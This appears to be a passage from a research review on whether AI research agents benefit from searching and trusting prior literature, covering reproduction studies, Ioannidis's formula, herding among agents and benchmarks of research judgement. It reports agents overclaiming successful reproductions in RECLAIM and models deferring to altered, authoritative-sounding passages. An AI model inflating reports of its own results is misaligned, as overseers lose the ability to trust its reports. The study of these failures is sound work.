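Removing the step in which the model analysed gaps in the literature reduced the overall score to 6.07, almost the same effect as removing search. Analysing what the model had already read was therefore nearly as important as finding more. Zhao and colleagues had trained the model to use all of these tools together, so some of each drop may come from the disruption of removing a tool it was trained to use.

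People also preferred the complete system's ideas to those of its rivals, but they did not rate the version without search, and nobody carried out the ideas. These scores are evidence that search makes proposals look better to judges. The failure of Claude's prepared ideas in the weak-to-strong project is a reason not to assume that those proposals would also work better.

### Where reading helps most

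Paper Lantern's second test, *9 Benchmarks* (2026), suggests that the benefit of reading varies greatly from task to task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for nine practical tasks, with and without the company's tool. The programs called another model, Gemini Flash 3, to do the work. Most scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Without the tool | With it | Main change |
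|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from PDFs | 0.318 | 0.572 | Read each section, then check the answers |
| Finding clauses in contracts | 0.444 | 0.764 | Select relevant sections, then check the clauses |
| Choosing examples for a prompt | 0.193 | 0.324 | Use more varied examples |
| Writing software tests | 0.625 | 0.870 | Write a test for each likely small bug |
| Classifying products | 0.505 | 0.666 | Look up similar labelled products first |
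| Reviewing code | 0.351 | 0.395 | Review three times and keep repeated findings |
| Writing database queries | 0.650 | 0.690 | Write seven and take the most common answer |
| Choosing which model to use | 0.744 | 0.761 | Test the choice on many splits of the data |
| Scoring summaries | 0.623 | 0.633 | Score each quality separately |

The company says reading helps most when the agent's first approach is structurally wrong. For product classification, the agent had asked the model to choose among more than 12,000 categories without any examples, and tuning would not have fixed that. For model selection, the first approach was already reasonable, so a paper could only refine it.

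This explanation is plausible, but the test does not show that the agent needed papers to correct its mistakes. In the PDF task, the agent without the tool cut out the middle of long documents, even though the other agent found that they fitted within the model's limit. The agent might have noticed this just by rechecking its program. The test did not include an agent that reconsidered its approach without reading papers, so it has the same weakness as a plan-change rate without a control group.

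Some of the improved programs also used more computing power. Reviewing code three times, or writing seven database queries instead of one, can improve accuracy without any new insight. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same number of model calls and let the agent without papers decide how to use them.

Reading helps most clearly when it supplies information that the model could not have learned in training. For the contract task, the tool found two papers published in March 2026, only weeks before the test. The ideas for database queries and product classification came from papers published in 2023 and 2024, which Claude may well have seen in training. Finding those papers may have helped mainly by reminding the model of a method at the right moment. An instruction to list known methods before writing any code might give some of the same benefit for less money.

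A stronger model will usually need fewer reminders, which may be why GPT-5 gained nothing from its arXiv tools while GPT-4.1 improved. But even a stronger model's training data excludes work published after its cutoff. Chen and colleagues' agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than GPT-5, and appeared to benefit from a survey, though the evidence is a single comparison.

Reading also helps less when a project has little room for improvement. SkyPilot tried its method on Redis, PostgreSQL, CPython and SQLite, which hundreds of programmers have optimised over decades. Any gains were too small to distinguish from noise. Programmers have probably already tried most of the published ideas that fit such projects, and may have adopted them.

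Sources also seem to help more when they closely match the task. Rival programs helped SkyPilot's agent more than papers did, and the agents in AgentRxiv advanced further with reports on their own task than with arXiv alone. An agent improving an existing system should therefore look first for code and logs from the same task, then search the wider literature if those do not suggest a promising experiment.

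## How far an agent should trust what it finds

The chance that a search misleads an agent depends on how reliable the sources are and how much weight the agent gives them. Over-deference, or giving a source more weight than its evidence supports, can lead an agent to build on a false result or abandon a good idea.

### Building on too little and giving up too soon

One team tried to take four research ideas all the way to publication with a system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Code for the experiments. The system treated the future-work section of an earlier paper as an endorsement of an approach its authors had never intended. Future-work sections describe things nobody has tested yet, so they are among the weakest support a paper can offer.

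A run in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows how an agent could abandon a good idea. The researchers removed the main method from five published projects, left the baselines in place and asked agents to beat them. In an extra test, they told the agent the missing method, which for one reinforcement-learning task was a diffusion model that generates additional experience for the program to learn from. The agent understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data. The program scored 71, against 3,395 for the baseline and about 4,100 for the original method. An agent that later found only that score in a log would think the idea was hopeless, although the run never tested it.

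The agents also trusted their own ideas too much. In the main experiment, an agent running on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times and beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs. It often committed to a method without first reproducing the baseline. Giving its best runs another 12 hours and $10 of model calls did not improve them. GPT-5 is now old, so this success rate is a poor guide to current agents. But running the baseline would help expose a weak idea, whether the agent had invented it or read it.

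### The chance that a single finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the chance that a positive finding is true, called its positive predictive value or PPV:

PPV = (1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false ideas among those that researchers test. The power, 1−β, is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none.

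Suppose the ratio of true to false ideas (R) is 0.25, the power is 0.5 and α = 0.05. Of 100 ideas, 20 are true and 80 are false. The studies detect 10 of the true ones and give false positives for 4 of the false ones, so 10 of the 14 positive findings, or 71%, are true.

Selective reporting lowers the PPV. Ioannidis adds a term, u, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers present as positive. If u is 10%, the same 100 ideas produce about 11 true findings and 11.6 false ones, and the PPV falls to 49%.

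| Evidence for the finding | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| One study with power 0.5 | 71% |
| One study with power 0.2 | 50% |
| One study with power 0.5 and selective reporting (u = 10%) | 49% |
| One study with power 0.2 and selective reporting (u = 10%) | 33% |
| The best of 12 independent attempts, with the other 11 unreported | 35% |
| Two independent studies with power 0.5, both positive | 96% |

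*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a version of the formula that makes negative results easier to weigh. A positive study multiplies the odds that an idea is true by (1−β)/α, which is 10 in the first example. By the same reasoning, a negative study multiplies them by β/(1−α), or about 0.53, so one failure lowers the chance that the idea is true only from 20% to 12%. If the study had a power of 0.9, the chance would fall to under 3%. An agent should therefore ask how likely a failed experiment was to succeed if the idea was good. The reinforcement-learning run above had no chance of succeeding even if its idea was good.

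These figures affect whether a search is worthwhile. Suppose a search turns up a promising result for three projects in ten, and half of those results are false. An agent that builds on all of them will be misled on 15% of its projects, which is above the limit of about 12% for the earlier $3,000 project. If it first checks each result using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, it will build on a false one in fewer than 1% of its projects. But if the test has a power of only 0.5, the agent will also drop half of the true results.

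### How well the formula fits machine learning

The formula comes from medicine and fits machine learning only roughly. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false and assumes that researchers use significance tests. But a training method may improve one model by 3%, another by 0.5% and a third not at all. Many machine-learning papers also compare scores without a significance test, so an agent has to guess α and the power from the number of runs and how much their scores vary.

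The formula has critics in medicine too. Goodman and Greenland (2007) call the argument partly circular because Ioannidis's model greatly reduces how much any study can show. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the findings in his examples had a 0.1% to 85% chance of being true, depending on the type of study.

The formula does, however, fit artificial intelligence well on selective reporting. In 2005, Ioannidis gave AI as an example of a field that was still experimenting with its methods and where "only 'best' results are reported". An agent can use the formula to see which weaknesses matter most, but it should not treat 71% or 49% as a measurement of the literature.

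### How often machine-learning results hold up

Attempts to reproduce papers provide more direct evidence. In a long-running effort published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%).

Agents now try to reproduce papers on a much larger scale. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from the ICML 2026 conference. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and the participants fully reproduced 266 (12%). At least one claim was false or disputed in 23% of the papers. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

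The other 49% may still be right. Some papers lacked the necessary code or data, and some tests were small. The organisers offered each of the first 750 applicants $20 of computing credit (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026), which would not pay for many full-scale training runs.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They picked one result from each of 100 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Four agents each tried once to reproduce every result, with a generous computing budget.

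| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

The agents were often at fault. In 63 of the 400 attempts, they rewrote a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, they followed the method faithfully and still missed the published result, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, chance, the hardware or the paper caused the mismatch. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the strongest current agents might do better.

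Because agents so often fail to reproduce true results, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of true results and no false ones. A failure then lowers the chance that a finding is true from 71% to about 60%. If the agent had to write the code itself and reproduces only 15% of true results, a failure lowers that chance to 68%.

### How models treat what they read

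Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, measured what happens when a text conflicts with what a model learned in training. They took 2,250 factual questions and altered the supporting passages, for example by swapping names or adding contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions under different conditions:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
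|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7% |
| An altered passage | 63.0% |
| An altered passage and a warning | 73.5% |
| An altered passage and instructions to compare it with memory | 78.1% |

The warning told the model to use the passage unless it conflicted with established facts. In the comparison, the model wrote down the answer the passage implied and then its own answer. It looked for the claim behind any disagreement and judged that claim before giving a final answer.

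The comparison helped most with swapped names, raising accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0%, and made almost no difference with distracting evidence. On three Claude models it added only two to five percentage points overall, while asking them to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by three to five. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the two answers, not from longer reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the altered passages, which may have affected its scores.

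Research papers are harder to check in this way, because a model often has no established fact to compare a new result with. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises research which found that models rely on memory for well-known facts but defer to a text when they are unsure. An agent is therefore likely to defer most on subjects that emerged after its training cutoff, where it is least able to spot a mistake from its own knowledge.

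An authoritative tone can make the problem worse. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites evidence that models often follow a coherent text presented as authoritative over their own memory, though newer models may resist more. This evidence doesn't show whether a famous laboratory's name has the same effect on a research plan. Researchers could test that by giving agents the same weak paper with different names on it.

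Models are also poor at recalling which papers have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 articles that had received a lot of public attention and been retracted months before the models' training cutoffs. The models described 82–88% of them as not retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, whereas the journal's notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

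The models made the opposite mistake, calling a valid article retracted, in only about 0.1% of their answers. An agent with internet access can avoid most of these mistakes by looking up whether each important paper has been retracted.

### Finding the weak point in a paper

A paper's numbers can all be accurate even when its evidence does not support its conclusion. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such problems. Their test, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks that a careful research intern should be able to do.

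One task involves an ablation study, in which researchers switch off parts of a method to find out what each contributes. The method has three parts, A, B and C, which can be on or off in eight combinations. The agent receives 150 experiment logs and a draft with the claim that A matters most. The logs cover only six of the combinations, and both missing ones have B on and A off. Accuracy rises from 60.1% with everything off to 78.0% with only A on, which seems to support the claim, but the results don't show whether B would have done as well without A.

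To solve this task, an agent has to notice what is missing, and agents are unreliable at related tasks. Across 20 combinations of model and scaffold, agents passed 45% of the time both on detecting inflated baselines and on auditing a reproduction. In another task, every number in a dataset ended in the same digits, a strong sign of fabrication. Only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed. The best combination passed 68.3% of all tasks.

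AARRI-Bench also tests whether agents defer to people. In one task, a supervisor tells the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 so that it fits the hypothesis. Only 40% of the combinations passed, but this understates how often the agents refused. Kimi K2.6 left the data alone and called the request scientific misconduct, yet failed because its written reply did not contain a phrase such as "cannot" or "refuse". In a harder task, a senior researcher wants to report only the one significant result out of 12 experiments, the same kind of selection that lowered the PPV to 35% in the table above.

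### Ignoring sound evidence

Agents can also give good evidence too little weight. The instructions in *ResearchGym* strongly encouraged agents to search the literature, but the agents rarely did. One agent, running in Claude Code, kept waiting for a training run that had crashed. It checked the log at least six times over about eight hours and found it unchanged each time. It noticed that the log had stopped updating but guessed that the output was delayed. In the project where a future-work section was misread, Claude Code repeatedly chose outdated software that it knew from its own training, despite explicit instructions to use newer alternatives.

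Warnings against over-deference could make this fault worse, and the evidence on that is incomplete. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the warned model still made some use of the passages, answering 73.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.7% when it had no passage. But these scores cover only altered passages, so they cannot show whether the warning also led the model to reject sound ones.

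If one passage in ten is misleading, a warning that raises accuracy on those passages by 10.5 percentage points adds about one correct answer per 100 questions. A loss of 1.2 points on the other passages would cancel that gain. Developers should therefore test a warning on sound and misleading sources in roughly the proportions the agent will encounter.

Broad instructions to be critical look riskier. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, they said yes for 58–100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. An agent that discounted every paper flagged this way would ignore most of the literature. In a check of 30 articles, some of the reported errors were not errors, others were trivial, and only two seemed potentially serious.

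### Checking a finding before building on it

An agent can guard against both faults by grading a finding, looking for replications, testing the key result for itself and keeping a careful record. The studies above measured the effects of only some of these steps.

Grading works best with factual questions, because asking for errors in general produces so many false alarms. The agent can record how many times the researchers ran the experiment, how much the results varied, how well they tuned the baseline, which comparisons are missing and how closely the setting matches its own. A simple scale might look like this:

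| Evidence | How the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| Independent groups got the same result in a similar setting | Build on it |
| One study with repeated runs, a well-tuned baseline and full comparisons | Reproduce the key result first |
| One run, a poor baseline or missing comparisons | Treat it as an idea to test |
| A suggestion for future work | Give it no more weight than the agent's own guess |

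The same scale should apply to failures. A single failed run should not rule an idea out, however confidently somebody describes the result.

The next step is to look for independent replications. If selective reporting has reduced a finding's chance of being true to 49%, one successful replication with a power of 0.5 and no selective reporting raises it to about 90%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula to several studies and shows that the power of the replications matters too. When there is one true idea for every ten false ones and at least three of ten studies are positive, the finding has a 74% chance of being true if each study has a power of 0.2, and a 90% chance if each has a power of 0.8. These figures assume that nobody hides negative results.

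Rerunning the original code is a weaker test than an independent replication. As The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out, the code may contain a bug that improves the results, and anyone who reruns it will reproduce the bug.

If nobody has replicated the finding, the agent should reproduce the key result on a small scale. Salunkhe and colleagues' method is a useful model. For each paper, they chose the published experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and they set the score that would count as success before any agent started. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes a similar precaution in ReplicatorBench, a test in the social and behavioural sciences. Agents must commit to a plan before they analyse any data, and some of the studies they receive do not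 replicate.

The agent should run the baseline first to check its own setup. If it has to rebuild the method, it should check each part against a number in the paper before starting a long run, as the successful agents in *RECLAIM* did. Quick reduced-scale tests were only slightly more common in successful attempts (62%) than in failed ones (49%). Most such tests show that the code runs but not that the method works.

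A reproduction attempt in *RECLAIM* cost about $12 on average, so several would use little of a $3,000 budget. But someone or something other than the agent should judge the result. The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but a separate model that inspected their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. A small test cannot show that a method will work at full size, so the agent should check again as it scales up.

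Finally, the agent should record what it measured separately from what it thinks the result means. For the failed reinforcement-learning run, the measurements were a score of 71, a baseline of 3,395 and no generated data at any checkpoint. "The method does not work" would have been a wrong interpretation of that result, because the method had no generated data to use. If the log separates measurements from interpretations, a later agent can reach its own conclusion and try the idea again with a working generator.

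## Whether agents that read the same work explore less

Companies often run many agents at once, most of them copies of the same model. Requiring them to check prior work could help each agent but still hurt the group. If a thousand agents read the same papers, they may all drop the same ideas and pursue the same few directions.

Suppose an idea is good, but an experiment has only a 50% chance of showing it. If one agent tests the idea and logs the result, and every other agent drops the idea after reading about a failure, the group has a 50% chance of losing it permanently. If ten agents tested it without seeing one another's results, all ten would fail only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), but the group would also run ten experiments on every bad idea. The calculation assumes that the ten failures would be independent, which is doubtful if copies of one model all make the same coding mistake.

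### The Zollman effect

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used computer simulations to study this trade-off. His researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each round has four steps:

1. Each researcher starts with a belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the new method is better.
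2. Those with a belief above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of the people they are linked to.
4. Each updates their belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The group learns only from results of the new method. If everyone returns to the old method, the group gets no more of these results and never discovers its mistake.

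Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who start out assigning probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better. The last two try it. The treatment is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance of both getting such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After all four share these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

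Zollman then compared larger networks, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. In a cycle, each researcher hears only from two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. Researchers in the cycle found the better method more often at every group size he tried, but they took much longer. Unlucky results in the cycle reached only two neighbours, so somebody usually kept testing the new method, but good results also spread slowly.

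In a 2010 paper, Zollman showed that strong initial opinions offer similar protection, because stubborn researchers need more evidence before they give up on a theory. His historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which later turned out to be largely right. In his account, doctors abandoned it after a large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the stomach. That history is disputed, because doctors may have lost interest before the study appeared.

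### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with different numbers and found that the effect usually disappears. Zollman had set the success rate at 50% for the old method and 50.1% for the new one, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round. Chance typically moves the result of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the difference the researchers are trying to detect.

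In a group of ten, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from sparse communication even at the original 50.1%. Groups of 100 researchers found the better method in 99.12% of runs with the complete network and 100% with the cycle, but they took an average of 20 rounds with the complete network and 1,977 with the cycle.

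Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that cutting communication is an odd remedy for a shortage of good data. A group can let every researcher use all the results and still keep some members working on the less promising method, or require more evidence before anyone abandons it.

Some agent research is in the range where sharing can mislead a group, such as a search for a 0.1% improvement with a single five-minute run. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project were outside that range, at least by the end, because their best method beat the earlier ones by a wide margin.

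A hundred copies of one model could be easier to mislead than a hundred people, because the copies may all start with the same opinion. Zollman's researchers start with random beliefs, so some of them usually favour the new method. If all four medical researchers had begun at 0.49, nobody would have tested the new treatment, and no change to the network would have helped. A shared starting opinion would therefore weaken the argument that sharing suits large groups of agents because they should produce plenty of data.

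### Mixed results with people

Experiments with people do not settle whether sharing narrows a search. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for high scores over 15 rounds. Each person could see the choices and scores of three others. Groups with shorter paths between members scored higher, the opposite of the Zollman effect. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied one another only partly and imprecisely, which preserved some variety. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

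Seeing an example can also narrow one person's ideas, an effect psychologists call design fixation. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers design problems such as a bicycle rack for a car. Those who first saw a sample design reused more of its features, including its flaws, than those who didn't. Terry Purcell and John Gero later found fixation among mechanical engineers but little among industrial designers, so it may depend on how people are trained. These studies are only indirect evidence about agents, and they measured resemblance to an example rather than whether a group missed a better design.

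### Agents that start in the same place

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave the Mason–Watts task to groups of 16 agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agents could choose any point on a 101 × 101 grid. Before they had any information, they picked the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 cases.

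In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first point at random. This raised the average score by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the choice of network changed it by less than three points. With the added sentence, the group came within a point of the maximum score in 62–76% of games, depending on the difficulty of the landscape, up from 25–54%.

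| Group | Moves close to a neighbour's last choice | Average distance between members at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 10 cells |
| Agents, default start | 77% | 2–3 cells |
| Agents, random start | 86% | 2–3 cells |

The agents with a random start copied most and still did better than the default agents, so copying was not the main problem. Copying spreads a good discovery when agents begin in different places, but agents that all begin in the same place have little to learn from one another. Networks with shorter paths also helped the agents that started at random, as they had helped people, but made no detectable difference to the others. He and colleagues tested only one model, and choosing a research project is much more like choosing among many related options with different costs than like choosing a point on a grid.

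Agents doing real research can also make similar early choices. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on improving a language model after its initial training. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76–87% of each agent's first data mixture. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and none ran a controlled comparison between the one they chose and an alternative. The agents could read one another's files from the start, so the agreement could come from shared habits, copying or both.

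Popularity signals strongly affect agents' choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared populations of agents with people in an older experiment on music downloads. When the agents could see what others recommended, their choices moved away from their independent judgments about nine times as far as people's had under weak social influence, and four times as far under strong influence. These ratios are rough because the tasks differed. Models that reason before answering were less affected, which suggests that newer agents may herd less.

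### A Society of AI Scientists

The largest study of agents reading one another's research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026, according to Torres. Maier (2026) summarises its results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

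In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. This is the most direct evidence that agents that read the same work explore less, but a list of papers with no ranking might not have the same effect as scores. Converging can also be sensible when the early leader is the best option, so the loss depends on how often the first good result turns out to be a dead end.

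Across the wider record, chains of citations between the agents' studies were no deeper than chance would produce, so the agents shared a literature but did not build on it in long sequences. This result is harder to interpret, but it looks more like agents building little on earlier work than like all of them following one paper. In the smaller AgentRxiv project, by contrast, Schmidgall and Moor found that agents improved by reading earlier agents' reports on the same task.

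The agents' work was also less novel than human work. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints and rated the human ones 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. The gap was much wider in continual learning, where models keep learning new tasks. Of 166 human papers on the subject, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. However, these human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour novelty, while the agent studies had passed no comparable selection.

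Neither comparison shows that reading the same work caused the lower novelty. Agents running on the same few models might have had similar ideas without a shared server, as the agents on the grid did. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a matching group of agents that could not read one another's work.

### What shared failures add

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a group of nine agents that share far more and still explore widely. Three agents propose experiments and six run them. The agents criticise proposals in a forum, form teams around different directions, and record failed directions in a register that every team can read. When a team stops making progress, the agents discuss the results and may reorganise.

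On Karpathy's training task, the team reached a given score in 34 experiments, while a single agent running Karpathy's loop needed 65. Gao and colleagues then started both from a program the team had already improved and gave them the same list of dead ends. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the first change that worked for the team, which concerned the order of two steps in the attention mechanism.

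The team and the single agent both had the list of failures, so the list cannot explain the team's advantage. Knowing what not to repeat did not give the single agent better ideas. The comparison matched only the number of experiments, and the team used more language-model tokens.

Gao and colleagues say that sharing failures reduces redundant work, and their logs contain examples of agents moving away from duplicate proposals. Their main results do not count repeated experiments, though, and they did not test the team without the failure register alone. The nearest test removed all sharing, including results, comments and the best program so far:

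| Task (measure) | Full team | No sharing | Fixed teams, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |
| Cell communication (odds ratio, higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.435 | 0.628 |
| Heart-risk prediction for drugs (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.853 | 0.807 |

Sharing helped on all three tasks, but only slightly on the last. On that task, isolated agents beat a team that shared everything but could not reorganise. On language-model training, fixing the teams in advance hurt results as much as removing all sharing. How agents divide the work therefore seems to matter about as much as what they read.

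### Ways to keep agents exploring

Assigning agents different topics is the remedy with the best evidence. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, and measured how much of each proposal had no match among similar proposals from the same group. The averages below cover all four areas. Papers that people published in 2026 scored 86% on the same measure.

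| Model | No assigned topic | Assigned topic | Assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 67% | 69% |
| K2 Horizon | 53% | 80% | 81% |

Giving agents topics made their proposals much more varied, and letting them read one another's work did not undo this. This was a weak test of the effect of reading, because only the second half of each group could see earlier proposals, and nobody ran the experiments. Giving every agent the same overview of popular tasks and methods, without a topic, did not make proposals more varied. The average fell from 38% to 34% for Llama 4 Scout and from 16% to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that all read the same survey may therefore need different assignments.

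Variety is useful only if some of the extra ideas are good. Expert reviewers rated the expected success of proposals at an average of 54 out of 100 when they matched a human paper and 47 when they did not.

There is also some evidence that agents benefit from sticking with a research direction. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a system called Station in which agents had to commit to a direction for a fixed period, and a supervising agent rarely let them switch. They also stopped regularly to reconsider whether their work was worthwhile. On one task, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of a paper's findings with both practices and 57.9% with neither. Because the two practices changed together, the commitment rule may explain only part of the difference. Station also cuts new agents off from shared knowledge for their first 20 turns, but this comparison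 did not test that rule.

Each agent could also draft a plan before it searches, but this would preserve variety only if the drafts differed. The default agents in the grid experiment made their first choice before seeing anyone else's, and nearly all chose the same point. Drafting first should therefore work better if each agent also gets its own topic, or if the group uses several models.

Letting only some agents read is closest to Zollman's sparse networks, but none of these projects compared groups with different shares of readers. The earlier example of a $3,000 project gives a rough idea of the cost, since an agent that skipped the search would lose $205 on average. If 100 of 1,000 agents skipped it, the group would lose about $20,500, or 0.7% of its $3 million budget. That is a small amount to spend on keeping a valuable idea alive, but it is wasted if those agents all rediscover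 the same published method.

A shared record could also point agents towards neglected work. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, let 13 agents build on a common record for nearly 12 days. After five days of concentrated search, the researchers added pages showing which directions the agents had neglected and told eight agents to read those pages first. Within a day, agents had begun exploring a new part of the problem, and the best final method used changes in that part. The researchers did no matching run without the new pages, so the agents might have moved on anyway.

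Agora measures crowding with an "effective" number of ideas. If pᵢ is the share of contributions in the i-th group of similar ideas, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten plans spread evenly over four ideas would give a value close to 4. If seven of the plans pursue one idea and the other three each pursue a different one, the value is about 2.6. A developer could compare this number before and after a group of agents checks prior work to see whether reading had narrowed their plans.

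Visible scores caused crowding in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which is a reason to share failures but hide rankings. AutoScientists does not test this combination, since its agents could see both the failures and the best program so far. Sharing failures can also lead every agent to drop a good idea after one unlucky run, as described at the start of this section.

The register should therefore show how many independent attempts have failed, and how likely each was to succeed if the idea was good. In the earlier example, one failed test with a power of 0.5 lowered an idea's chance of being right only from 20% to about 12%. Three such failures would lower it to 3.5%. Waiting for three failures before dropping an idea reduces the share of good ideas lost from one in two to one in eight. With five-minute runs, the two extra attempts add at most ten minutes per idea. With $3,000 projects, they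 cost up to $6,000 per idea, so the group would have to reserve them for ideas that could be worth the expense.

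## How to test an agent's research judgement

Developers who require agents to check prior work also need to know whether the agents do it well. Searches, papers opened and references cited are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than judgement. When Li and Zhao's scaffold forced an agent to open more papers, the agent's accuracy did not change. An agent that reads one decisive paper and changes its plan shows better judgement than one that cites fifty papers and keeps a plan that several of them undermine.

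A useful test must measure whether the agent made the right decision after reading. That depends on research judgement, which is skill in choosing what to work on, what to try next, what to believe and when to stop. Each decision must also be scored by what the agent could have known at the time, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Suppose an agent can choose a method with a 60% chance of working or one with a 40% chance. It should choose the 60% method, but that method will still fail four times in ten, and a test scored only on results will count every failure as poor judgement.

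A failed project also contains many decisions, and the final result does not show which of them were wrong. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores decisions one at a time. Each case in its benchmark consists of a description of a project's state and a question, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon the direction. A small model trained on such cases chose the right answer 89.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model. But a program generated all 2,000 cases and their answers from fixed rules, so the small model may have learned the rules rather than judgement. Another model answered 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, and its answers matched those from the rules on only 15.

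A test of research judgement needs right answers that nobody has simply stipulated, and these are hard to find. Researchers have tried expert opinion, the papers a field later published, hindsight about real projects, and reviews by people who had already studied the same question.

### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI-safety proposals as people who work in the field. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have motivated 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They added some questions of their own, bringing the total to 45, and the model generated 135 new proposals from these questions.

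Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

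Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a clear winner, meaning that the same strongly confident researcher had scored both and the scores were at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs.

| Who chose | Pairs | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers, one scoring each proposal | 85 | 77% |
| Other researchers, one scoring both proposals | 50 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 92 | 60% |
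| Claude Fable 5, low effort | 92 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5, proposals for different questions | 74 | 69% |

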